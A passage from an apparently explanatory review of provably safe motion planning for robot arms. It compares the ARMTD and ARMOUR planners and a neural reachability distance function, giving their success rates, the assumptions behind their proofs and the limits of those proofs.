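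The proof still depends on unproved assumptions. Michaux and colleagues obtained σ by sampling a million arm positions, which does not rule out a lower value elsewhere. They also assume that the torque changes continuously, but the real arm receives a new command a thousand times a second and holds each command until the next. Their model leaves out friction, although they say it could be added.

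### Success rates and collisions

Both papers include 100 simulated tasks among random boxes. They compare their planners with CHOMP, which penalises collisions without forbidding them and can therefore return a path that hits something.

| Arm | Planner | Reached goal | Stopped safely | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, six joints | ARMTD | 84 | 16 | 0 |
| Fetch, six joints | CHOMP | 82 | 0 | 18 |
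| Kinova Gen3, seven joints | ARMOUR | 92 | 8 | 0 |
| Kinova Gen3, seven joints | ARMTD | 72 | 28 | 0 |
| Kinova Gen3, seven joints | CHOMP | 87 | 0 | 13 |

A planning step averaged 273 milliseconds for ARMTD on the Fetch and 365 for ARMOUR on the Kinova, both within the half second available. Both planners relied on a powerful graphics card. ARMOUR reached more goals than ARMTD even though it had to allow for a 3 per cent error in every link's mass, while ARMTD received the true values. Michaux and colleagues think this is because ARMOUR's sets fit the arm more tightly. The crash figures for CHOMP overstate the danger in practice, since a separate collision checker would normally catch colliding paths before the arm moved.

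Holmes and colleagues suddenly placed a box, a vase and a quadrotor in front of a real Fetch arm as it moved. A motion-capture system located the objects, and the arm replanned without hitting them. ARMOUR moved a real Kinova arm holding a two-pound dumbbell. The planner allowed for a 3 per cent error in the dumbbell's mass, about 27 grams, and treated the arm's own masses as exact. These demonstrations did not measure a failure rate.

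Later planners apply the same method to other tasks. *Serving Time* (2023) also bounds the contact forces on an unfastened object resting on the arm. *Certifiably Safe Manipulation of Deformable Linear Objects via Joint Shape and Tension Prediction* (2025) extends ARMOUR to wire harnesses by predicting the cable's shape and tension.

### What the proof costs

ARMTD cannot choose safe motions outside its family of trajectories. At speeds above about 0.4 rad/s, it considers only accelerations that would change a joint's speed by at most a third of its initial value per second. If a joint starts a new plan 0.3 rad from its stop and is moving toward it at more than 0.45 rad/s, even the plan that slows it most will overrun the stop. Full braking at the paper's acceleration limit of π/3 rad/s² could stop the joint in time from 0.79 rad/s.

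ARMOUR's simulations used an even narrower family of plans, in which each joint had to end within π/48 rad (3.75 degrees) of its starting angle. A joint that takes the largest step every time averages about 5 degrees a second, so a quarter turn takes about 18 seconds. A wider family would allow faster motion, but it would also enlarge the reachable sets, so the planner would reject more plans near obstacles.

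The arm can also get stuck, because each plan covers only one second. Both papers include seven harder tasks, such as reaching through a small window. With waypoints on a straight line to the goal, neither planner completed any of these tasks, though neither crashed. With waypoints from RRT*, a path planner that explores by growing a random tree, ARMTD completed five of the seven tasks in each paper, and ARMOUR completed six.

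The proof also assumes that the obstacles do not move and that the planner knows a region that contains each one. If a person reaches into the space the arm needs for braking, the plan is no longer safe. Both papers say the method can be extended to moving obstacles, but neither proves it.

The method does not compute the set of safe states. If it finds no plan, the state may still be safe, because a motion outside its family of motions might succeed. A value function can filter the commands of any controller, while ARMTD and ARMOUR can only use another planner's goal to guide their own search for a motion. They also require an arm that can stop and hold its position. Lunardi and colleagues describe such methods as exploiting the structure of a particular kind of robot instead of applying general tools for safe control.

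### Learning the distance to the swept volume

The 2023 paper by Michaux, Chen and colleagues replaces the set computation with a neural network. The network receives the joints' starting angles and velocities, the accelerations of a plan and the centre of an obstacle. For each link, it predicts the distance between the obstacle and the volume the link sweeps during the whole plan. Michaux and colleagues call this a reachability-based signed distance function, or RDF. The distance is negative if the obstacle and the volume overlap.

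The training labels come from polynomial zonotopes. For each link, a program computes the sets for all time intervals, enlarges them by the size of the obstacle, encloses them in one convex shape and measures the distance from the obstacle's centre to the surface of that shape. For the seven-joint Kinova, this computation took 1.6 seconds per query, while the network took about a millisecond. The planner accepts a plan if the predicted distance to every obstacle is at least 3 centimetres.

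The table shows how many of 500 simulated tasks each planner completed with the Kinova, depending on the time allowed for each plan.

| Time per plan | ARMTD, 5 obstacles | RDF, 5 obstacles | ARMTD, 10 obstacles | RDF, 10 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 487 | 401 | 466 | 321 |
| 0.3 s | 479 | 398 | 301 | 319 |
| 0.033 s | 0 | 384 | 0 | 306 |
| 0.025 s | 0 | 377 | 0 | 293 |

The network is useful when the arm has to replan 30 or 40 times a second, which ARMTD could not do. With more time, ARMTD usually did better, probably partly because the network uses a 3-centimetre margin and a convex shape, which fills in the space inside the arc that a link sweeps.

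Neither planner had a collision in these tests, but only ARMTD's plans come with a proof. In a separate accuracy test, the network's mean error was 0.55 centimetres and its largest was 11 centimetres, far more than the 3-centimetre margin. If an error of that size overstates the distance, the planner can accept a plan that hits an obstacle. The stop at the end of each plan does not prevent this, because the same network is used to check the path to that stop. An optimiser may make such errors more likely to affect the chosen plan, since it favours plans for which the network overstates the distance. Michaux and colleagues say that safety guarantees depend on bounding the network's error, which they leave to future work.

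An engineer could keep the proof by using the network only to search for a plan and then checking the chosen plan with zonotopes. On a graphics card, ARMTD took 10 to 20 milliseconds to build the arm's sets and about as long to prepare the constraints for 20 obstacles. Most of its planning time went into the search, which the network could speed up.

The later paper *Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres* (2024) uses conformal prediction, which gives a probability of the kind discussed in the previous section instead of a proof for every plan. *Funnel planning and control for manipulators using neural Signed Configuration Distance Functions* (2026) trains a neural network to estimate how far the joints can turn before the arm touches an obstacle. It handles the wrist separately. For each main-joint position on a grid, it takes the distance the main joints must turn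 and the distance the wrist must then turn, and combines them as the square root of the sum of their squares. Distances of 0.3 and 0.4 rad, for example, combine to 0.5 rad. The smallest combined distance gives the radius of a region of joint angles that the method estimates to be free of collisions. Because the network and the grid are both approximate, this region is not proven safe.
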